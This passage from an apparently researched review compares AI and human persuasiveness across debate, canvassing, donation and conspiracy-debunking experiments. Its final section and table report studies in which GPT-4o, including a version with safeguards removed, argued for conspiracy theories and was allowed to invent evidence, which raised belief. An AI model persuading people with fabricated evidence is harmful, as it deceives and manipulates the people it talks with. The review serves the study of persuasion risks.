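A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because returning debaters had one from before the coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9.

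These estimates are imprecise because each person had few conversations. Random laypeople had about eight each, and even the debaters had only about 18 in the first experiment. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that one debater's own average could be wrong by 8 points or more in either direction. The researchers therefore used a method that moves each person's result towards their group's average, and moves it further when the person had fewer conversations. Someone who moved 18 persuadees by an average of 15 points would get an estimate much closer to 8.

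The method is sensible because most extreme results from so few conversations are luck, but it also makes an exceptional person hard to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without pulling the estimates together. Three of the 318 results were then significantly above AI's average. Luck could easily explain these, since chance would produce about 16 such results if every persuader were exactly as good as AI.

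The researchers also estimated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being more persuasive than AI, assuming that ability follows a bell curve within each group. This is reasonable evidence that people who can match AI in this format are rare. But a bell curve fitted to a few dozen debaters is weak evidence about the world's most gifted persuaders, who may not belong to any of these groups.

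AI's lead was fairly consistent across topics and persuadees. It was significant on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 46 of the 49 subgroups examined. It was larger among persuadees who initially opposed the policy. AI led by 8.7 points at a fairly low level of initial support, compared with 3.7 points at a fairly high level. People who already agree have less room to move, so AI and human persuaders will tend to get similar results with them.

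### Professional canvassers

Debating champions don't usually change ordinary people's minds for a living, so for the third experiment the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the list of topics a week in advance and competed for the same £1,000 prize.

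AI's persuasive effect was 5.9 points larger than the canvassers'. The canvassers' effect of 6.9 points was close to that of the selected laypeople, but the canvassers were arguing about policy, and their experience was in raising money. They also had less help than the debaters, since they received no payment for research, had no practice conversations and did not choose the topics.

The fourth experiment was much closer to their normal work. The firm, Appco UK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. In the experiment, 18 of its canvassers asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the same charity. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in their previous research on political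 action. The conversations lasted a median of ten minutes.

Claude raised 14.7 percentage points more of the £1 bonus than the canvassers did, according to the revised version of November 2026. In the June 2026 version, the difference was 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. Either difference is large when the most anyone can give is £1.

The June version also compares each side with a control group that had an unrelated conversation. Claude raised 17.2 pence more than the control conversation and the canvassers raised 6.4 pence more, so the researchers described AI as nearly three times as effective. The difference in pence is a better guide than this ratio, which is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were at the top of that range, Claude's would be less than one and a half times as large, and if it were near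 zero, the ratio would have no useful meaning.

The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. The people being persuaded rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven approaches the researchers asked about, including six it had no instructions to use, and found it more empathetic. They gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led them to rate everything about their partner more highly.

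Surprisingly, the canvassers did only slightly better than a chat about something else, despite their years of experience with the charity. Typing to a stranger probably suited them badly. Appco's donors had given an average of about £36 each, and a canvasser asking for that much on a doorstep can use their voice, manner and the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face. The experiment is good evidence that AI is better at raising small sums by text, but weak evidence about which would raise more in the street.

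### Why did AI only draw level in formal debates?

AI did less well in a contest judged by observers. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides take turns arguing for and against a motion and an audience decides who won. Each debate had six turns. Five raters who did not know which side was the AI read each debate, picked a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

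Llama won 51.2 percent of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally scored it higher than people on aspects of presentation such as clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same as people on most matters of substance, including how convincing its arguments were and how good its evidence was.

The 51.2 percent win rate, or 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, is compatible with a small advantage for either side. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, but raters of the same debate probably tended to agree, so the margin could be as much as 10 points. The ranking is also rough. If the debates were evenly divided, each human debater took part in only five, and different motions might have changed the order.

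Still, five of the 20 people scored higher than Llama, whereas no one matched AI in the experiments on attitudes. One likely reason is that Llama is older than most of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used. They point out that even earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters. But the two studies also measured different things.

A rater can decide that one side argued better and still disagree with it. For example, a monarchist might vote for the republican speaker for giving better rebuttals, without changing their mind about the monarchy. Another rater might learn a new fact from the losing side and move a little towards its view. Debate judges often reward structure and good rebuttals, which need not have much effect on what people believe.

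Debates also put both sides in front of the same audience, so their effects partly cancel out. Suppose an AI's case for a motion would raise support by 12 points if people heard it alone, and a person's case against it would lower support by 9. In separate conversations, the AI is clearly more persuasive. If the two effects add up, the whole debate will raise support by only 3 points, and the audience may be almost evenly split on who won.

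The two measures are related, though. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own position before and after each debate, and found that they tended to move towards the side they judged to have won, whether it was Llama or a person. The better arguments may have persuaded them, or raters who had been moved for some other reason may have concluded that the side they now agreed with must have won. To find out how well wins predict changes of view, researchers would have to measure how often a model wins debates and then how much the same model changes people's views in conversations without an opponent.

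A third difference is that a debater in front of an audience can't respond to each listener. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the person being persuaded could raise an objection or ask a question, and the AI could answer at once. A model that is good at answering them can't use that skill on a rater who only reads the debate.

### Conditions that may have favored AI

The strongest human opponents in these experiments all had to type. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. At a normal speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, a debater could have said nearly 240 words in that time. AI would also lose most of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation, because people can't follow AI speech much faster than human speech. When the researchers slowed and shortened AI's replies to match the debaters'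 typing, it only tied with the coached debaters, so a spoken contest might be close.

Hearing or seeing the persuader may matter less than the speed of speech. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and a field experiment in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared people with AI. Both also concerned politics, and a fundraiser or a salesperson may depend more on personal contact.

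The block on pasting text probably hurt the experts most, because they had the most prepared material. A debater might arrive with eight hours of research and then have to retype every statistic. Outside an experiment, a campaigner could send prepared paragraphs, links and images, or use AI to help write replies. None of the experiments tested a person working with AI, although many professionals would now work that way.

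The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and most would never meet them again. A politician's supporters, a doctor's patients or a salesperson's regular customers may be persuaded partly because they know and trust the person. The experiments were designed to exclude this advantage so that they compared what each side wrote. The results therefore apply better to first contacts, such as a message from an unknown campaign volunteer, than to advice from someone familiar.

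No politicians, salespeople, lawyers or negotiators took part in these experiments. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside the lab. Linch uses a much broader idea of persuasion, which includes building relationships, gaining attention and influencing large audiences. Linch also suggests comparing AI with professionals at their own work, such as salespeople making sales and diplomats negotiating, and ranks exceptional people, like Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, above these professionals. Only the donation experiment came close to testing professionals at their own work, though they worked in a chat window instead of on doorsteps.

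AI also benefited from a previous study, which had found that giving information was the best strategy for changing political attitudes. The researchers prompted the models to concentrate on this, while most of the human persuaders had to find their own strategy. Without these instructions, a model might have had a smaller lead over them. However, the coached debaters could read the instructions and see how the AI carried them out. They still had to type the facts themselves, and they lost by 4 points.

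Other features of the design probably reduced AI's lead. In the experiments on attitudes, AI's result was an average across several models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Someone trying to persuade the public would use the best model available and might spend time improving its instructions. The debaters also picked the topics, an advantage few human persuaders have in ordinary life.

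## What do the comparisons show when pooled, and why do they disagree?

The experiments described so far conflict. AI beat champion debaters in one but only matched ordinary survey workers in another. A meta-analysis combines such results into a single average. The main one, published in December 2025, found almost no difference between AI and people. However, the experiments it combined differ widely, and it includes none of the 2026 experiments.

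### Putting different scales together

Researchers who pool these experiments have to combine ratings from 0 to 100, ratings from 1 to 5 and shares of quiz answers. They usually convert each result to Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

To calculate g, researchers subtract the human group's average from the AI group's and divide by the standard deviation of the two groups combined. Suppose people average 59 on a 0-to-100 scale after talking with an AI and 55 after talking with a person. If the standard deviation is 25 points, g is 4 / 25 = 0.16. The standard deviation depends on the issue and the participants. If opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 4-point difference would give a g of 0.27.

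Hedges' g also corrects for small samples. With 100 people in each group, the correction multiplies the result by 0.996, so it hardly matters here.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for English-language papers with persuasion or a related word in the title, up to May 22, 2025. They accepted a study only if it compared AI and human persuasion directly, used separate groups of participants, measured some form of persuasiveness and reported enough statistics to calculate g. Of the 49 papers they read in full, they rejected 38 because of the papers' methods and 4 because the papers' authors did not supply missing data.

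The remaining seven studies provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The average g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If the standard deviation is again 25 points, AI was half a point ahead of people, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies and found an average g of 0.01.

The 12 estimates would differ even if AI had the same lead in every experiment, because each comes from a limited sample. A statistic called I² estimates the share of the variation beyond what chance would produce. It was 76 percent, so about three quarters of the variation probably reflects real differences between the experiments, known as heterogeneity.

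I² doesn't show how large those differences are, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that AI's true lead in another experiment of this general kind could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that is between 5 points behind people and 6 points ahead. So AI could be clearly better in some settings and clearly worse in others, even with an average near zero.

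### What went into the average?

Seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the other five come from dialogues with GPT-4 or Claude. Eight of the 12 measure attitudes or beliefs, two measure perceived persuasiveness, one measures what readers intended to do, and one measures which quiz answers people chose.

Nearly half of the participants come from a study in which the AI and the people used different media. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared live chats with Claude to videos made by people. In one experiment, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the same policy. The chat and the video each raised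 support by about 13 percentage points.

Their other experiment covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as 30- to 60-second campaign ads when the researchers counted supporters, and slightly less persuasive when they used the full five-point scale. The meta-analysis classifies both experiments as interactive, although only the AI side was interactive.

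The estimate that stood out most in AI's favor came from a small experiment, the debates in which GPT-4 had personal data. Hölbling and colleagues thought tailoring was the likely reason. The September 2026 correction weakened that explanation by leaving it uncertain whether the data had helped GPT-4.

### Why the combined model may overfit

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the format, the topic or the family of AI model explained the differences. None of these was significant on its own. A statistical model that combined all three accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies, and all three became significant. In that model, for example, single messages appeared much less favorable to AI than dialogues, by 0.49.

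The researchers warn that this model may overfit, describing the peculiarities of these studies instead of a general pattern. It has six adjustable numbers for only 12 estimates. Each of the seven studies also has its own combination of format, topic and model family, so seven adjustable numbers could match every study's average exactly. With six, the model could appear to explain much of the variation even if none of these factors mattered.

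Some of its results are also hard to believe. GPT-3 is rated as more persuasive than GPT-4. For Claude in the quiz, the published coefficients add up to a g of about −0.07, slightly worse than people. But quiz takers followed Claude's advice more often than human advice, and a standard conversion of that difference gives a g of about +0.18. Either the statistical model fits the quiz badly or the quiz was entered into the analysis with a different value.

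### Has the average changed?

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) found a similar average before chatbots became common. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, it found no overall difference between AI and people, though AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. The review covers virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, most of them older than today's language models, so it is mainly of historical interest. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, the review found that AI influenced behavior more than people did in one-way communication, such as newscasts, but not in live chats. In the newer experiments, however, AI has done best in live conversation.

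In *AutoSynthesis* (July 2026), Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues used AI agents to find, read and pool the papers. Across 20 estimates from 8 studies, AI was more persuasive than people on average, with a g of 0.143, an interval from 0.059 to 0.226 and an I² of 88 percent.

This is weak evidence that AI's lead over people has grown, because the system could compare AI messages with any control text, including texts on unrelated subjects, and not just with messages written by people. Its seven estimates on politics average 0.18, yet they come from Bai and colleagues and from Goldstein and colleagues, who found AI about as persuasive as people or slightly less so. The average could hardly be that high unless most of these estimates compared AI with no persuasion. One of the experiments had no human-written messages.

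The system also counted the three experiments by Bai and colleagues twice, once from the preprint and once from the published article, so they account for 6 of the 20 estimates. Another estimate comes from a study that measured which messages people preferred, and the researchers acknowledge that including it was an error.

Taherinezhad and colleagues consider 0.143 and 0.02 broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work on reanalyzing studies. That tolerance is too wide here because, with a standard deviation of 25, 0.20 is 5 points, which is more than most single political messages change attitudes.

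Neither average includes the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI changed attitudes by 4.1 to 8.2 points more than the various groups of people did, or a g of roughly 0.16 to 0.33 on the same assumption. All of these differences are above the top of the 2025 interval, so a new meta-analysis with the original rules would probably produce a higher average.

### The direct comparisons side by side

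In the table, "level" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | Model | Format | Human comparator | Outcome | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Real propaganda | Agreement | 3.9 percentage points behind |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Single message | Lay writers | Attitude | Level |
| Karinshak and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single message | Health agency posts | Ratings, attitude | Ahead, with selected drafts |
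| Chu and Liu | GPT-4 | Single story | Stories from earlier studies | Beliefs, intentions | Mostly level |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4 | Single message | Political consultants | Attitude | 2.4 to 3.0 points ahead, but level on left-leaning positions |
| Caffier and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | Single message | Behavioral scientists, lay writers | Share of a donation | 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points ahead |
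| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Debate | Lay debaters | Agreement | Ahead with personal data, level without |
| *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Dialogue | Lay persuaders with bonuses | Quiz answers | 7.6 percentage points ahead |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Chat against video | Advocate's video, campaign ads | Attitude | Level or slightly behind |
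| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* | Four models from 2025 | Chat against video | Campaign video | Policy support | 6.8 percentage points ahead |
| Belluzzo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Formal debate | Experienced debaters | Raters' verdicts | Level |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | Dialogue | Laypeople, debaters, canvassers | Attitude | 4.1 to 8.2 points ahead |

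Three explanations could account for much of the disagreement: newer models are more persuasive, AI does better in dialogue than in single messages, or some studies compared AI with less persuasive people than others did. Only the third can be separated from the others with any confidence.

### Different human comparators

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several groups of people on the same issues, using much the same procedure, and AI's lead over random laypeople was twice its lead over coached debaters.

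But GPT-3 only matched survey workers writing for a prize, while newer models beat champion debaters. AI's lead grew even though the human side became stronger, so weak opponents can't be the main reason why some studies favor AI. Something else must have changed in AI's favor.

### Newer models

The best evidence for newer models comes from two studies by overlapping teams. A few months after Chen and colleagues reported their results, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 on the same tuition policy. The chats raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with about 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study. The human videos raised support by almost the same amount in both studies (13.5 and about 13 points), although the later video was much shorter.

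But the researchers had also changed the instructions. Chen and colleagues told Claude to build rapport, show compassion and listen, as canvassers learn to do. In the later study, the chatbots received either a plain request to persuade or instructions to use information. These chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 in the earlier study.

Message length could explain much of the improvement. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, even though the models were just as new. Newer models may still be more persuasive for the same number of words, but these two studies can't show it.

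The four models in the later study ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even the weakest was well ahead of the video, so AI's lead did not depend on one unusually good model. But all four were from about the same generation, so the differences between them are weak evidence about progress over time.

### Dialogue instead of single messages

AI leads more often in the table's dialogues than in its single messages, but the models in the dialogues are also newer. None of these experiments tested GPT-3 in conversation against people or compared GPT-5.4's fixed political messages with human ones. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, they found single messages only 0.048 less favorable to AI than dialogues, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.10. That interval is consistent with either a sizeable advantage from dialogue or no advantage.

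Two studies don't fit the pattern. In one, which used single posts, GPT-4.5 raised more money than people did, so AI can lead without a conversation. In the other, Chen and colleagues gave Claude a live chat and the human side only a video, and Claude still did no better. Argyle and colleagues, who had no human persuaders, also found that GPT-4 gained no clear advantage from conversation over a fixed message.

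These results suggest that dialogue alone is not enough to make AI more persuasive than people. It may still help when a model uses the extra turns to supply much more material, as the newer models did. To separate the effects of model and format, researchers would need to give an old and a new model the same instructions, then test both models and people in single messages and in dialogue. They would also need to control the length of what each one writes, since a newer model might otherwise be more persuasive just because it writes more.

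### Different outcomes

The choice of outcome may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) gave AI and human authors the same prompts and found AI ahead on every measure, but its lead was smaller for changes in attitude and behavior. Studies that use ratings of the message could therefore overstate AI's lead. Differences in outcome can't explain all of the disagreement, because Bai and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues both measured attitudes to policies on scales from 0 to 100, but only Hackenburg and colleagues found AI ahead.

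## Can conversations with AI durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

In a study published in *Science* in September 2024, talking with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the data, but the corrected data give much the same overall result. Other experiments have found similar or somewhat smaller reductions. The *Science* study had no human debunker, so it doesn't show that AI reduces these beliefs better than people do.

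### How the experiments worked

Psychologists have often assumed that facts can't change a conspiracy believer's mind because the belief meets a psychological need, such as for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that a standard leaflet may fail because it doesn't address the reader's own reasons. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, and a language model can answer whatever evidence a person brings up.

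The researchers ran two main experiments with Americans from an online survey platform. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers kept only participants who had described a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or more and accepted the summary as accurate.

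Software then assigned about 60 percent of them to a debunking conversation. GPT-4 Turbo received each person's theory, evidence and rating, and was told to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. They talked for three rounds. The control group also talked with the AI for three rounds, but about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone knew they were talking with an AI. Afterwards they rated the same sentence again.

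The control group is especially important because the researchers selected people with high ratings. Some would have happened to give an unusually high rating the first time and a lower one later, even without persuasion.

### How far did belief fall, and for how long?

In the analysis published in 2024, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment (interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). These effects are several times larger than those of most political messages.

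Most reports of the study give a 20 percent fall in belief, which is the drop in the average rating as a share of its starting level. Someone whose rating falls from 80 to 64, for example, has had a 20 percent drop but still thinks the theory is probably true. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who had the debunking conversation ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The conversation therefore made about one in four believers doubt the theory, while most of the others became less sure of it or did not change.

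The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. The interval for the change over two months ran from about −2.2 to 2.3 points, so any rebound was probably small. About 14 percent of participants did not return. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

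The conversations also reduced belief in theories that people might be expected to defend strongly, by about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and about 12 for theories about COVID-19. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The interval for that estimate ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the effect may have been very small. The sample also included few people who organize their lives around a conspiracy theory, since everyone had agreed to take a paid survey and talk with a chatbot.

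### Other beliefs, intentions and accuracy

Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

Belief fell more, by 9.4 points, in the theories that a person had believed at the start, but it also fell by 3.3 points in the control group, so the conversation itself accounts for about 6 points. The conversation may have made people more skeptical of secret plots in general, or they may have applied the same kind of reasoning to a few related theories.

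In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. After the debunking conversation, participants were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less likely to say they would join a protest supporting it, but few had planned to before the conversation. The researchers did not check whether participants unfollowed any accounts.

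To check whether GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by making other false claims, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 of its claims from sample conversations on the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was mostly accurate, though 128 claims are a small part of what it wrote in more than a thousand conversations.

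About 1 percent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in these conspiracies. This is encouraging, but the estimate is based on only about 25 people and is extremely imprecise.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems that the researchers found after learning that some of their published numbers were hard to reproduce. The paper's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the code, and an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset.

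The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the corrected screening, 748 people remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses now include the 2,044 of them with complete ratings, compared with the 2,190 participants reported in the paper. The summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts two months, but omits the separate effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points. Those figures and the other detailed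 results above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

Losing about 7 percent of the participants is unlikely to change the main result much. If the correction only removed people, the effect among them would have to be about 15 points larger than among everyone else to shift the overall average by one point. The correction may also have changed some of the remaining records, but the unchanged figure of 20 percent suggests that this made little difference. Results for subgroups, such as believers in a particular theory or the people most attached to one, are more sensitive because they depend on far fewer participants.

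It is unclear whether *Science* has finished its evaluation and published a final correction. The researchers have prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so the correction will probably appear soon if it has not already.

The mistakes are embarrassing in such a prominent paper, which won a prize in February 2026 from the association that publishes *Science*. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that the case shows why journals should rerun a paper's analysis from its data and code before accepting it.

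### Have other experiments found the same thing?

Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth. This is useful support because it comes from outside the original team, but without effect sizes, it's unclear whether the reductions were as large as in the original study.

The original researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Average belief fell by 14.6 points after a debunking conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. They also tested variants of the conversation, and only telling the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument greatly weakened the effect.

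*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues on the Anti-Defamation League's website, examined theories with a long history and close links to prejudice. Each participant endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events, and discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

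In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied people in the US and the UK with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Belief in conspiracy theories about health may be harder to change than belief in theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the most common subject in the original study, because it affects decisions people make about their own bodies. This is the best-documented test by researchers who did not work on the original study.

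A model may also have less evidence to cite against a theory that is only a few days old, because investigators have published little. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

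The table shows how much further belief fell after a debunking conversation than in the control group.

| Conspiracy theories discussed | Participants | Extra reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any theory the participant chose (GPT-5.2) | 539 | 13.1 |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 |
| COVID-19 theories | 372 | 7.9 |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | 472 | 7.0 |
| Assassination of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 |

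All five reductions are statistically significant. They are a little smaller on average than those in the original study, and the three on sensitive or recent subjects are clearly smaller. GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo had, so these results don't show the improvement that newer models seem to have made in political persuasion. But two models tested on different samples are weak evidence about a trend.

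A lack of evidence doesn't seem to fully explain the smaller effects in the two assassination studies. Belief fell by nearly the same amount in both, even though investigators had published more about Kirk's killer than about the man who shot at Trump. The AI also relied more on facts and reasoning in the conversations about Kirk, while in those about Trump it more often asked questions and warned against drawing conclusions when so little was known.

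In both assassination studies, a third group read a list of the known facts. The conversation reduced participants' belief in their own theory by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The chatbot could answer each person's suspicions, but it presumably also gave them more material than the list did, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a conversation.

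Participants might also have lowered their ratings to please the researchers. Rabb and colleagues tested this by telling one group that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without giving counterarguments. This group would have known what answer the researchers wanted, yet their belief fell only about 4 points more than the control group's. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the warning did. Among the 266 participants who had started with an unfavorable view of Jews, the conversation also raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group, though ratings did not change significantly among participants as a whole.

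Later effects were less consistent than in the original study. About half of the change in antisemitic beliefs remained after a month. People who had discussed the Trump shooting with the AI were less likely two months later to suspect that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

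### Does it help if the debunker is an AI?

If people accept correction more easily from an AI, for example because it has no political side, the same arguments would work less well coming from a person.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that presenting the chatbot as a human expert made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points across the conditions, while belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by only about 5. All 955 participants had a debunking conversation, so there was no control group. Of the people assigned to the supposed expert, 47.5 percent dropped out, compared with 42.7 percent of those assigned to the AI. The result held when the researchers assumed that the people who left had not changed their minds.

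Ballot and colleagues told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the replies. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 13.8 points under the human label and 7.9 points under the AI label, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference, but they gave these ratings only after the conversation.

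The 5.9-point gap between the labels is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human, leaving 182 in that group, but made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the 87 had changed as much as people in the AI group, the gap would have been about 4 points, and if they had not changed at all, it would have been less than 2.

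The difference in subject may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since people may distrust an AI more on medical questions. Attitudes to AI may also have worsened between the two studies. Neither study found that people were easier to persuade when they thought the debunker was an AI, so the AI's success probably doesn't depend on people treating it as a special authority.

### Could a person do as well?

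The "human expert" and the "journalist" in these experiments were language models. None of the experiments compared AI with real people, so they can't show whether AI is better than people at debunking conspiracy theories.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. This would be difficult for someone who did not know which theory would come up. Even believers in the same theory give many different reasons. Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims that people made in support of the "Great Replacement", the idea that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, and found that 60 percent of the claims came from only one participant each.

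A historian who has studied the Kennedy assassination for years might still match an AI on that subject, and a friend might have more influence than either. In the experiments on policy, AI out-persuaded champion debaters who had prepared for their topics, so it would probably also persuade better than most people trying to debunk an unfamiliar theory by text. This inference is drawn from a different task. Researchers could test it by giving human debunkers the participant's theory, a search engine and time to prepare.

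Conversations with AI can be compared only roughly with earlier ways of reducing belief in conspiracy theories. A 2023 systematic review by O'Mahony and colleagues found that most of the interventions it examined had little effect. Costello and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 estimates. The effects in their own two experiments were 1.15 and 0.79.

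Those two figures overstate the difference. People with ratings below 50 could not take part, so the starting ratings were close together, with a standard deviation of only about 15 points. If the standard deviation had been 25 points, the same reductions would be about 0.67 and 0.49 standard deviations. Many earlier studies also had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories they had not yet heard, or included people who barely believed the theories to begin with.

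Even so, the AI conversations probably worked better than most earlier methods. Their advantage may be smaller on health, where Ballot and colleagues compare the effect they found for conversations labeled as AI (0.63) with the average for conventional corrections (0.40).

### Can AI also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories?

If AI debunks by supplying facts, it might be less persuasive when the facts contradict its argument. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reported three experiments on this question with 2,724 Americans. An expanded version, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), added a fourth experiment, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

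Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for or against it. Starting near the middle left people room to move in both directions, which committed believers would not have had. The instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
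|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |

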